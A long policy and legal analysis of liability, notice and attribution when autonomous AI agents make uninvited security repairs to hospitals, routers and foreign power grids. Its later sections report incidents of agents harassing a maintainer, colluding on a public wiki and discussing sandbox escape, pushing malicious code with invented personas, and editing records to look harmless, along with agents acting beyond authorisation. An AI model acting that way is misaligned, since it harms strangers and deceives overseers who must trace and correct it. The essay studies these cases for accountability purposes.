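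The lenient German standard makes sense for a passer-by who breaks a window to put out a fire, because people hesitate to help if one careless mistake could ruin them. It is less convincing for an operator who prepared the agent months in advance. Internet News' *Is it Right For Hackers to Fight Fire With Fire?* quotes a security researcher, Ken Dunham, who warned people thinking of removing the Storm worm uninvited that they could not know whether they were changing a child's computer or a department's server. An operator who knows this in advance can limit the agent to tested or reversible changes.

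A lawsuit over a failed update suggests what gross negligence might mean for defensive software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its losses at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence because it alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the claim to fail or to yield only single-digit millions of dollars. *Commitments and Contingencies*, in CrowdStrike's annual report filed in March 2026, lists the case as still in discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. An agent that changed a hospital's gateway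 without trying the fix on a similar machine would be open to much the same criticism.

The operator might also argue that the repair saved the hospital more than it cost. If the intruders had a 10 per cent chance of causing a €10 million loss, the repair was worth €1 million on average, five times the cost of the outage. Under the European draft, courts must disregard such benefits unless it would be fair and reasonable to count them. That seems a sensible starting point, since the operator would be asking the hospital to pay for a gamble it had not agreed to.

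In the third version, the hospital has left the service open on purpose. A supplier uses it to monitor dialysis machines, a replacement connection is due on Friday, and until then two members of staff are watching for intruders. The agent closes the service anyway. If the operator should have realised that the hospital would object, section 678 of the German code makes the operator liable for the resulting damage, even if the repair was technically perfect. Under Book V, the operator would have no reasonable ground for acting, so it would lose the helper's special protection and be subject to the ordinary rules on damage unless the hospital later approved.

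Much therefore depends on what the operator should have realised. If an administrator had written "leave open until Friday, supplier access" beside the firewall rule, the agent could easily have read the note, though the operator might never have seen it. On the sensible reading, what the agent could easily find out counts against the operator, since otherwise operators would benefit from not looking. The agent could reasonably have assumed the hospital wanted the flaw closed if there had been no sign of its plan.

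The operator could also argue that section 679 applies because a hospital has a duty to protect patient data. That section lets a helper disregard the owner's objection if the owner would otherwise fail to meet a duty that serves the public interest in time. But the hospital also has a duty to keep dialysis running, and it is much better placed than a stranger to weigh the two.

Delta raised a similar objection to CrowdStrike's update. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, and the judge allowed a computer trespass claim to proceed on that basis. If a paid vendor can face such a claim, a stranger who ignores a clear instruction has a weak defence.

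### Nobody to ask and nobody to sue

All these duties assume that the owner can contact the helper. The operator in the hospital example left nothing, so it met none of them. An unsigned list of changes would have met only part of the duty to report, and the hospital still could not have asked for the port to be reopened or recovered any files the agent had copied. An operator could meet most of these duties by leaving a working contact address under a false name, as Alexey did on the routers he altered.

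Compensation is even harder, because an operator who answers messages may still disappear when asked to pay. Delta sued CrowdStrike within about three months because it knew which company had sent the update. CrowdStrike also had the money to meet claims, having recorded about $178 million in expenses, after insurance, for the incident and related matters over two financial years. If the night repair had taken the laboratory offline, the hospital would have had a strong claim in some countries but no one to sue.

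The hospital might not even know whether the repair had caused the outage, because the intruders had been on the same machine and could also have broken something. When one of several events caused the damage but nobody can prove which, the European draft presumes that each person responsible for one of those events caused the damage, unless that person proves otherwise. That helps a claimant who can name at least one of those people, but the hospital can name neither the operator nor the intruders.

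A compensation fund could fill part of the gap. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of hit-and-run drivers from a levy on motor insurers, which works because drivers have to buy insurance. Uninvited repairers don't have to, so a fund for their victims would have to charge somebody else, perhaps security companies or AI developers, and the careful ones would pay for strangers' mistakes. The hospital would also still have to show that a repair had caused its loss.

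### How far the analogy goes

A neighbour who covers a damaged roof knows whose house it is and can guess what that owner would want, but someone who repairs 100,000 routers can only guess what most owners would want. If 1 per cent of them had left their routers open on purpose, the repairer would act against the wishes of 1,000 people without knowing which ones. A court would judge each case separately, by whether the repairer should have realised that the particular owner would object. It would probably find that the repairer could not have been expected to realise this, even though the repairer could be almost certain that some owners would object.

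Mass repairs can still fall under the doctrine when the helper does not know the owners' names. Under section 686 of the German code, a helper who is mistaken about whose affairs they are managing has the usual rights and duties towards the real owner. But compensation works poorly for small losses spread over thousands of people. If one repair in 200 fails, 500 of the 100,000 owners lose their connection, and few will sue over a wasted evening. The European draft also disregards trivial damage.

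Scale is a weaker excuse for failing to notify, because someone who can find and change thousands of machines automatically can usually send thousands of notices too, though not all will reach the right person. *Vom Dilemma zwischen aktiver IT Sicherheitsforschung und Recht* (Fiebig, 2024) describes a project that used 52 known attackers' public keys to scan the internet for machines they had compromised. The project found nearly 20,000 such machines and automatically reported them to those affected, partly through CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team.

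The helper's legal status is a bigger difference. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duty has to fall on someone else. Both European texts ease the liability of helpers who lack full legal capacity, such as children. Those rules protect people who cannot fully answer for their choices, and that reason does not extend to an operator who chose to run an agent.

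Agency law, which governs when one person is liable for another's acts, is a better guide. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, may be liable even when the agent departs from instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, and notes that agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm. A broken gateway is a foreseeable result of giving an agent the means to enter and change strangers' machines, so an operator that does so would struggle to avoid liability on that ground.

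The developer may be liable too, though probably not to the hospital. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for defects without proof of fault. Only individuals can claim under it, so it could help a patient injured by the outage but not the hospital that lost €200,000.

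The helper's motive is also harder to establish when software chooses the intervention. Suppose an operator's agent cleaned the hospital's gateway only to stop attacks on the operator's own company. The operator could say it never meant to help the hospital and so did not owe it the report that Book V requires. Jansen criticises the European draft for following a theory that makes the owner's claims depend on the intervention being justified, since an owner needs even more protection from a selfish intruder than from a friend. The German code partly avoids the problem because a person who knowingly treats someone else's affairs as their own, without any right to, still owes the owner notice and an account. That rule is better for autonomous defenders, because the owner should not have to prove that the helper meant well before getting an explanation.

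Finally, asking has become much easier. Jansen notes that economists who study the doctrine explain it as a contract the two sides would have made if reaching each other had not been so hard. The neighbour with the damaged roof might once have waited weeks for a letter from abroad. An agent can email the hospital, telephone its night desk and look for posted instructions within seconds, although a person may take an hour to answer. During that hour, the agent can do only the urgent part of the repair. If intruders are about to encrypt the records, it can cut their connection at once and let the hospital decide what to do about the foothold and the flaw, provided the block holds.

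## Attribution and notice between states

An agent could call a foreign power company as easily as it could call a hospital, but a government that runs the agent may not want it to. The call would reveal that this government had been inside a foreign network, and the company's own government would ask what else the intruding government had been doing there.

Suppose the armed forces of state A run an autonomous defender. It finds a foothold in the remote-access gateway of a power company in state B, deletes it, closes the flaw and leaves without a message. The company has the same complaints as the hospital. But B's government may also treat the entry as a hostile act by another state, and may blame the wrong state.

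### Technical, legal and political attribution

*Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, divides attribution into technical, legal and political parts. For the power company, technical attribution means linking the entry to a particular server, program or team. Legal attribution means showing that the entry counts as state A's own conduct under international law. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold another government responsible, usually by saying so in public.

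B might manage one of these without the others. Its investigators could identify the server within a day and never learn who rented it. Its government could be certain that A was responsible and say nothing because the two are allies. Romania's delegate told the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) that on 13 July 2026 Romania and other countries had condemned hostile cyber activity by groups that they said Russia controlled. The condemnation was a political attribution, which a government can make without publishing its technical evidence.

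UNIDIR defines attribution as allocating responsibility for a malicious operation, which excludes helpful operations. But B cannot tell at first whether the entry was malicious, so it has to investigate either way.

### What the UN norms ask of states

In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how governments should behave online. The norm on attribution, in paragraph 13(b) of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), is that states should consider "all relevant information" after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences.

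Under paragraph 28(f), in the part of the report on international law, states must meet their international obligations regarding wrongful acts attributable to them. The experts cautioned that signs that an activity came from a state's territory or equipment may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They did not say how much evidence is enough or whether the accuser must publish it.

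In 2021, another expert group explained the norms in more detail in a report to the United Nations General Assembly. It advised a victim to consider an incident's technical features, scale, impact and context, and to consult the state from whose territory the activity seems to come. The victim should notify that state, which should acknowledge the message. Acknowledging it does not mean agreeing with it. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit organisation, complained that the group never mentioned accountability in connection with state behaviour.

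States then negotiated for four more years in a working group open to all UN members and adopted the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) by consensus. It reaffirms the earlier reports but does not specifically address paragraph 13(b). Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, explains that delegations discussed attribution but disagreed sharply. Some insisted that each government decides for itself whom to blame. Cuba, China and Pakistan wanted an impartial international body to decide, while Russia argued that "undisputable technical facts" must support any accusation.

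A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has taken over this work and held its first full session in July 2026. Its specialist groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), the forum has inherited the eleven norms and the old disagreements, and it decides by consensus, so any state can block a change. The 2015 and 2021 texts therefore remain the agreed position on attribution, and probably will for some time.

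### Applying the norms to a helpful act

The guidance on attribution is written for a state that has suffered harm and wants to know whom to blame. The victim has a duty to notify the suspected source. No norm calls for a state that has repaired a foreign machine to notify anyone.

The norms cover help that a state has requested. Under paragraph 13(h), states should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. The 2021 group suggested a standard reply giving the timing, nature, scope and terms of the help on offer. A's agent gave B none of this information, all of which would have been useful to B.

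Another norm, paragraph 13(j), encourages states to report vulnerabilities responsibly and share the remedies. A could have followed it by sending B the details of the flaw and letting the company fix it.

One passage from 2021 does seem to apply to an uninvited repair. It encourages states to put in place laws and policies ensuring "comprehensive review and oversight" of their own cyber activities that may affect another state's critical infrastructure. The wording does not require an intention to harm. On a natural reading, A should therefore have some process for reviewing its agent's work on B's grid. But A would run this process itself, and the passage gives B no right to see the results.

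### When the repair is the state's own act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Courts and governments treat many of its articles as statements of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, with no general exception for good intentions.

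Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army or police, is the conduct of the state. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the conduct of an agent deployed by a military cyber command is therefore the state's, whoever or whatever carried out the individual action. That seems right. Article 7 adds that an organ's conduct remains the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so A could hardly escape responsibility by saying that its agent had picked the power company without asking.

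Private contractors come under Article 8, which attributes their conduct to a state only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. This standard can be very demanding. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, organising and equipping rebels, and even selecting their targets, did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did.

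If A tells a contractor in writing to clean that particular gateway, the repair is A's act. The approved operations of American companies under the August 2026 memorandum would very likely meet this test. But if A pays a contractor to run a defensive agent and the agent chooses the power company itself, attribution to A is much less certain. Autonomy therefore makes little difference to a state's responsibility for its own forces, but it may weaken its responsibility for contractors, which gives governments a reason to outsource the work. Under paragraph 28(e) of the 2015 report, states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. This offers B some protection, but B would first have to show that the contractor was a proxy.

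### Whether a repair abroad violates sovereignty

Attribution to A matters legally only if the repair also broke a rule, and states disagree about whether it did. They all accept that sovereignty applies to computers on their territory, but they dispute whether entering such a computer without permission is unlawful in itself.

In May 2018 the UK's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, gave the first ministerial statement of the British position in his speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*. He accepted that international law forbids intervention in another state's affairs, which lawyers usually take to involve coercion, but he did not accept a further rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means. On this view A's repair is probably lawful, since closing a flaw doesn't coerce anyone. A commentary published on Just Security, an American law and policy site, singled out his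 statements on sovereignty and countermeasures as the more groundbreaking parts of the speech.

The African Union took the opposite position in 2024, stating that unauthorised access by one state to computers in another can violate sovereignty without any minimum level of harm. On this view, A's repair would be a violation even if it worked perfectly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential academic study, takes a position between these two. It treats causing physical damage or a loss of function as a violation of sovereignty, along with taking over an inherently governmental function such as policing, but reports no agreement about lesser effects.

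In 2019 French police took control of a server in France that ran the Retadup botnet and used it to make the malware delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. No government is known to have protested. This may show that states tolerate useful repairs in general, or only those that a friendly police force announces under its own name.

The simplest way for A to resolve the problem is to get B's consent. American military teams look for intruders on allied governments' networks at those governments' invitation. Without consent, A might plead necessity, which Article 25 allows when an act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. If a blackout in B would also cut the power to A's hospitals, the danger might be serious enough. But if A could have telephoned B, the repair was not the only way to avert the danger.

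### Notice before countermeasures

A could not justify the repair to B as a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Under Article 49, a countermeasure may target only the state responsible for the original wrong. Even if the foothold belonged to spies from a third state, that state's wrongdoing would not excuse A for entering B's power company.

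The rules on countermeasures matter more for what B might do next. Article 52 requires the injured state to call on the other to meet its obligations, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The main reason is that a countermeasure is meant to change the other state's behaviour, which is difficult if that state does not know what it is supposed to stop. Notice also gives a wrongly accused state a chance to say so.

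An injured state may take urgent measures needed to preserve its rights without first announcing them or offering talks. On its wording, this exception does not remove the duty to ask the other state to comply. In a cyber incident, that request could be a single message sent minutes before the measure.

Wright went further, saying that a state responding to a covert intrusion need not always give prior notice, because it should not have to "expose highly sensitive capabilities" in defending itself. Secrecy would still have to be necessary and proportionate to the original wrong. Just Security criticised the speech for leaving unclear how widely this applies, and described it as a departure from the International Law Commission's view that notice must come before every countermeasure. That overstates the conflict, because the Commission makes an exception for urgent countermeasures. The British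 position departs from the Commission's text only when a secret countermeasure is not urgent.

The UK's worry is reasonable, because if B tells C that it is about to disable a particular server, C can move its files to another. But B could make a general demand, such as "stop interfering with our power grid", without naming the server or the method. That would probably reveal little about B's capabilities. Giving no notice at all protects more secrets, but it also removes the best chance of discovering that the accusation is wrong.

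### Blaming the wrong state

Suppose A's agent reached the power company at 2.10 a.m. through a rented server in state C. The foothold belonged to criminals who planned to sell it. To apply the fix, the agent restarted the gateway, which cut the control room's view of 14 substations for six minutes but did not interrupt the power supply.

B's investigators find a connection from C, some deleted files and a brief loss of contact with the substations. They cannot find the criminals' foothold, because the agent removed it. They conclude that C was rehearsing a blackout and then deleted the evidence.

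Under paragraph 28(f), the server's location is not enough to blame C. But the wider context that B should consider under paragraph 13(b) also points to C, which has spied on B's grid before. Some invented numbers show how careful analysts could still get this wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of past entries to the grid were C's work and 30 per cent were the work of criminals. A quiet entry with no theft or ransom demand is typical of half of C's operations, but of only one in twenty criminal ones. The probability that C was responsible is then

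(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 96%

The analysts have not considered that a stranger may have been trying to help. A careful repair can look much like a state's preparations for a future attack, because both avoid obvious damage. Suppose the analysts give the helper explanation an initial probability of 5 per cent, reduce the other two in proportion, and assume that nine in ten helpers would leave traces like these. The probability that C did it falls only to about 85 per cent, and the probability of a helper is about 11 per cent.

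What happens next depends largely on whether B gives C notice. If B sends C its accusation and the server's address, C can deny involvement and perhaps hand over the hosting company's records. Those might not identify A, but they could show that the customer was not C's government. If B instead secretly disables a computer system in C's transport ministry, C sees an unprovoked attack. C would be legally right, because a countermeasure against a state that did nothing wrong is itself wrongful, even if B made an honest mistake. C might then retaliate against B.

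A could stop this with one message. Since May 2024 the UN has maintained a directory of official contacts for such incidents, which its secretariat tests every six months. But no UN norm specifically requires A to correct B's mistake, and A has reasons to keep quiet. Admitting the repair means admitting the six-minute outage and the intrusion, and may reveal that A was already watching the criminals or the grid.

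Some of that secrecy is unnecessary. A could tell B when the agent entered, what it deleted and what it changed without explaining how A had learned of the foothold. A should do so preferably before the repair, and otherwise as soon as the repair is finished. If A waits until B has accused C, B may suspect that A is covering for an ally, and A will need records from the time of the repair to prove otherwise. An impartial attribution body, of the kind that China and others proposed, might help clear C, but it would need those records too.

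### Review at home

A government that conceals an operation from a foreign state may still have to tell its own legislators. The American rules are among the most developed. Section 3093 of title 50 of the US Code defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. The president must approve a covert action in a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees, normally before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may at first limit the report to eight senior members of Congress.

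If A were the United States, the repair of the flaw in the systems of B's power company would be secret enough to qualify as covert action. But it is doubtful that closing a flaw influences political, economic or military conditions. One lawyer could argue that the repair protected B's economy, and another could reply that it left conditions unchanged, as intended.

The definition also excludes traditional military activities, and Congress has classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional. If the armed forces carried out the repair, it would be reported to the defence committees under separate rules. Section 395 of title 10 requires written notice to those committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. But whether an operation is sensitive depends largely on the Defense Department's own estimate of risks such as collateral effects, detection and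 retaliation. If officials rated the repair low-risk, the committees might learn of it only in a quarterly briefing.

Malik and colleagues criticise American law for requiring notice within 48 hours of an operation to kill or capture a named person, while covering military cyber operations only in quarterly briefings. They overlook section 395, which makes the contrast less stark than they suggest. They are right that which committees see an operation depends on the legal authority the government used. None of these rules provides for telling B or the power company.

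### A 72-hour notice to legislators

In an October 2026 paper, Malik and colleagues propose a more uniform system that starts from three levels of attribution. Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted, operational attribution identifies the unit that deployed it, and command attribution identifies the commander who authorised it and what that commander knew or should have known. Proof at one level does not establish attribution at another. For example, if B traced the agent to A's armed forces, it might still not know which officer had approved it.

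These levels serve courts and other states, so the proposal adds a fourth for the public of the state that sent the agent. The government would notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous offensive system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and would confirm that officials had established who deployed and authorised the system and had assessed proportionality. The body would later publish a redacted finding.

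To discourage empty paperwork, the oversight body could question the officials who did the review in closed session. According to the paper, it is harder for several people to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to write a false statement. This is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has tested it in secret oversight.

Malik and colleagues scored six oversight bodies on whether they can access secrets, demand evidence, meet in private and publish findings, and on whether their remit covers AI and cyber operations. Five of the six have some statutory claim to secret material and can meet in private. But the researchers found that the laws granting access often exclude the operations a notice would describe.

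| Oversight body | Access to secrets by law | Obstacle to receiving notice of a current operation |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| US: congressional intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military operations follow separate rules |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no legal right to secret briefings |
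| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Yes, but the government can refuse | It oversees the intelligence services, not the military's cyber forces |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law withholds ongoing operations and the instructions behind them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |

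By this count, at most one of the six, the American committees, could lawfully receive the notice today, and then only for covert action. To check their reading, the authors had three separate instances of a language model score the same laws. All three agreed about which bodies could receive a notice, although they matched the authors' scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases. This modestly supports the main finding, but the statutes themselves are stronger evidence for it.

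Malik and colleagues prefer the Canadian model for reform. A Canadian minister can stop a parliamentary committee from examining an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee when an operation is authorised, so that it would know the operation existed even if it had to wait to examine it.

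Their historical evidence is weaker. They argue that no legislature reviewed three operations in advance: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges; the destructive NotPetya malware; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. But secret briefings leave little public trace, so the lack of a known briefing doesn't prove that none took place. All three operations were also hostile, so they are a poor guide to repairs.

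### Why the defensive exclusion fails

The proposal excludes "purely defensive AI tools" so that a reporting duty does not discourage states from defending themselves. This exclusion is sensible for an agent on its own government's network. If state A's agent removes malware from A's tax office, the affected owner already knows whose agent it is, and no foreign government will mistake the repair for an attack.

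The exclusion does not work in the power company's case. A would not have to notify anybody, because its agent had a purely defensive purpose. But the agent entered a foreign network, interrupted a control room and set two other states against each other, and none of those effects depended on A's motive. The word "defensive" is also easy to stretch. American officials have described some operations inside foreign networks as "defending forward".

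Requiring notice would also discourage defence less than feared. The notice would be due within 72 hours of authorisation, so it need not delay an urgent repair, and it would go to a committee that already handles secret information. The requirement applies to each deployment, so an agent that repairs 10,000 machines under one authorisation would not generate 10,000 notices. Staff would still have to prepare the notice and answer questions, but that burden is small compared with the risk of an unexplained entry into another country's grid.

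A better test would be whether the agent may change machines outside the deploying state's own networks without the consent of those responsible for them. This would exempt work on the tax office's machines and work done by invitation, but cover uninvited changes to the power company's machines. A committee that had received such notice could read about B's accusation against C, recognise what might have happened and press the government to speak up.

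Even then, the timing of the notice would need to change. If A authorised its agent on 1 March to protect energy companies in the region, the notice would be due by 4 March. The agent would make the repair in June, three months later, at a company nobody had named in advance. For an agent that chooses its own targets, the committee would also need a report after each foreign intervention, or at least after each one that interrupted a service. A could write that report only if it knew which of its agents had entered the gateway and what the agent had done there.

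## Tracing an AI agent's action to a responsible party

State A can at least question the people who run its agents, but the hospital has only its gateway and whatever remains in the logs. To hold somebody responsible for the repair, an investigator has to show which agent instance (one running copy of an agent, with its own memory and accounts) made the change, which model it ran on, which operator was running it, and which instruction it acted under.

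### Four links, four kinds of evidence

The gateway's logs might show that a rented server connected at 03:12 and that a file was then deleted. The hosting company might confirm that an agent was running on that server. But one server can host a dozen agents, so the investigator also needs the agent's command log, with timestamps that match the gateway's.

Linking the instance to a model takes different evidence, because operators can usually choose the model and change it at any time. The best evidence is the model provider's record of requests, if it shows the model producing the same commands just before they reached the gateway. The agent's writing style is much weaker evidence, and so is the name it gives itself, because anyone can tell an agent to use any name.

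Knowing which model an agent runs on narrows the search for its operator to the provider's customers, unless anyone can download the model, in which case it hardly helps. A payment record may supply a name, though the account holder could have lent out the password or lost it.

Even an operator who admits running the agent may dispute what they told it to do. The evidence needed is the text of the instructions as it stood at 03:12, since a copy made the next day may differ. The gym-booking agent runs on OpenClaw. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating instructions in text files that the agent itself can rewrite. Either the operator or the agent could therefore have written a line such as "fix any flaw you find".

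Small doubts add up along the chain. If investigators are 90 per cent sure of each of four links, assuming the earlier ones are right, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

Three incidents in 2026 show how far tracing can get in practice. The agents involved annoyed or harmed strangers rather than defending anyone, but an investigator would have to trace the same four links after a defensive intervention.

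### An operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the change. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent, which then published an 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh's character.

Shambaugh asked readers for forensic help and used a method from one of them, Robert Lehmann, to reconstruct the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. On The Shamblog, he treats this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

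Regular posting for 59 hours is good evidence that software was running the account, since no person could keep that up, but it is weaker evidence that the agent attacked without being told to. The attack came eight hours in, when the operator could easily have been awake, and a single typed instruction would have left no trace on GitHub. The regular activity may also reflect little more than a timer, because OpenClaw prompts its agents every 30 minutes by default. When Shapira and colleagues ran similar agents in a laboratory, people initiated most of the actions, and most of the apparently autonomous ones still involved somebody noticing a failure or restarting a job. Buggy timers may partly explain why people were involved so often.

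Shambaugh accepted that the log could not show whether the operator had ordered the attack. Analyzing the agent's activity by time of day did not help, because much of it was in reply to other people and so the pattern probably showed when American users were awake. The agent's own account did not settle the question either, because in one comment it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had given itself this guidance.

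He then invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove control of one of the agent's accounts, a claimant had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from that account. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, the operator called the project a "social experiment", apologised, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication.

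The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A court order to one provider would have produced only part of the record. Shambaugh notes that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. A key test can show who controls an account, but the only account of what the agent was told comes from the anonymous operator, who has an obvious interest in the answer.

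### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki that the agents were using to share answers to web-research tasks. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 self-given names over six weeks, or about five posts per name. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one instance could use several names and several instances could share one.

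The account names were the most visible evidence, but they were weak evidence. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half of them referred to OpenAI, for example "OpenAIResearcher". But a prankster could have chosen such names. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes the researchers' report that the agents also posted under what looked like an administrator's name, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e".

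The timing was more convincing. Activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki that the researchers could tie to OpenAI, and they inferred that staff there had found the agents and shut them down. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the stop to 22 June, less than a week after the busiest period began. A prankster would have had no particular reason to stop then. The evidence was still circumstantial, but it made a public accusation reasonable.

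Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that OpenAI confirmed its role within about a day. In a statement quoted by CTech, the company said that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

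The researchers had a large advantage because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. If a customer had been running the agents, proving that they used an OpenAI model would not have identified the operator. The public posts also couldn't show why the agents had gone to this wiki. Willison suggests that training may have led the model to choose it. If so, no written instruction mentions the wiki, and an investigator couldn't find the cause even with every prompt.

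Another volunteer, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published data to his own agent and had it look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his group found likely traces on at least 14 websites, most of which nobody had linked to a company. A repeated phrase may connect two sets of posts, but it doesn't identify an operator. It also becomes weaker evidence once it is public, because anyone can copy it.

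On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. Constantin points out that the deadlines in the EU code of practice cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category neatly. A report to the Commission is also little use to the wiki's human moderator, who had started deleting the posts on 2 June, three months before OpenAI publicly confirmed whose agents had written them.

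### An operator that had kept transcripts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could trace its agents much further because it was running them. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped the tests within about an hour and then reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, partly with software and partly by hand. In 10 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Staff traced 17 of the 19 such actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two, both in the same run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

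In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Someone looking only at GitHub might have mistaken the agent's several accounts for several attackers. They could also have mistaken several agents for one, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The agent had also edited some of its earlier activity to look harmless, so the public pages were unreliable evidence of what it had done.

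AISI's records were most useful for checking whether faulty instructions explained the agents' behavior. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its intended limits. But agents in some other runs behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior. An outsider could not have made this comparison without the transcripts.

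Even with the transcripts, AISI cannot say for certain when the agent's output reflected an understanding that the targets were real. AISI was also examining its own conduct, and it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The value of such a review depends on the reviewers' access. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in three outside researchers but set the terms of their review. Nolan reports that the researchers could examine roughly one week of events and had only a few days at the company's offices.

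### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

Shambaugh's key test came after the event and depended on the operator's willingness to take part. Proposed agent identifiers would build a similar check into the agent from the start. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend them for critical infrastructure, with each agent's traffic carrying a lasting credential that the receiving organisation can verify. They want governments to agree on compatible standards before incompatible company standards become established.

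The check would use digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. Verification fails if even one character of the signed text is changed.

For the hospital repair, a registry would confirm the operator's legal identity and sign a certificate linking that name to the operator's public key. The operator would then sign a delegation, a short statement allowing the agent with a certain key to take certain actions until, say, 06:00. The agent would sign its own messages to the hospital, including the time and a number used only once, so that nobody could copy and resend an old message.

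The hospital's software would check the chain in reverse. It would verify the message with the agent's key, the delegation with the operator's key and the certificate with the registry's key, then confirm that nobody had withdrawn any of them and that the action was within the stated limits. These checks could take less than a second and wouldn't require the operator to be awake.

A valid chain shows that whoever held the agent's key was acting under a delegation from whoever held the operator's key. It also preserves part of the instruction, because the agent cannot rewrite a signed delegation as it can an OpenClaw text file. It does not prove which model the agent used, because the operator can write any model's name in the delegation. To prove that, the hospital would need a signature from the provider, or from hardware that can certify what software it is running. Mittelsteadt and colleagues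 want more funding for research on such checks, known as runtime attestation.

The delegation doesn't give the hospital's permission either. A perfectly signed intrusion is still an intrusion, though the hospital would know whom to call.

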